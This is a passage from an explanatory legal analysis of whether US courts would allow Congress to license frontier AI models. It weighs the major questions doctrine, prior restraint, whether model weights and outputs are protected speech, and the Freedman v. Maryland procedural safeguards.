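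The doctrine would not stop Congress from creating a licensing system. Mark and Scher think the law would have to make clear that the agency may impose major restrictions, such as stopping the publication of weights, but wouldn't have to list every restriction. An article in War on the Rocks likewise predicts that clear authorization will be the only durable basis if courts extend the doctrine to AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic about open models and thinks the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating them.

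### Free speech and prior restraint

Even a clear statute could conflict with the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher say the government must show direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and they find no clear precedent for a speculative risk meeting that standard, even an existential one. In the closest case, in 1979, a judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

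Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what an AI model writes is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government decide which answers a model may give. An article in Lawfare goes further, treating language models themselves as "pure speech". If courts accepted that, a licensing law would face strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. After the June shutdown, the policy writer Dean Ball called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and asked who outside the labs could bring such a case (quoted by thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*). Legion, a customer that lost access, is one possible plaintiff. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, published earlier in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, expressed doubt that free speech would stop heavy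 regulation of AI.

The usual reply treats the parts of a model separately. In the 1990s a court found that the government could not require a license before the mathematician Daniel Bernstein published his encryption software, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. That ruling never became binding precedent, and it didn't extend to code that only a machine reads. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are that kind of code, because they work mainly as instructions to a computer. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law restricts weights because of what they do. This reply is convincing for weights but less so for a hosted model, whose users want only the text it writes.

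The law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI's output has no protected speaker behind it, but that courts still give some protection to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. On that view, a licensing law would have to meet a more lenient standard than if the output itself were protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect at least what people write with a model's help.

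A court's review would also depend on what the tests measure. A rule about shutdown times has nothing to do with what a model says. An exam on pathogens is about a particular topic, so a judge might apply strict scrutiny to it, though the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think biological weapons would fit this precedent better than loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. An American version of China's pass rates for political content would have almost no chance of surviving review. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression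 at risk. An official who disliked a model's politics could find a safety reason to refuse it a license.

If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing system would need the safeguards they have required since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors. Officials must follow clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

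The first three safeguards would improve a licensing law anyway. The fourth would rule out the core of the precautionary design, the requirement that the developer prove its model safe. That safeguard would not apply if courts saw the license as neutral toward content, like a permit for a rally in a public park. Congress can't know which view courts will take, but it could hedge by requiring the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and requiring the licensing authority to justify any refusal.
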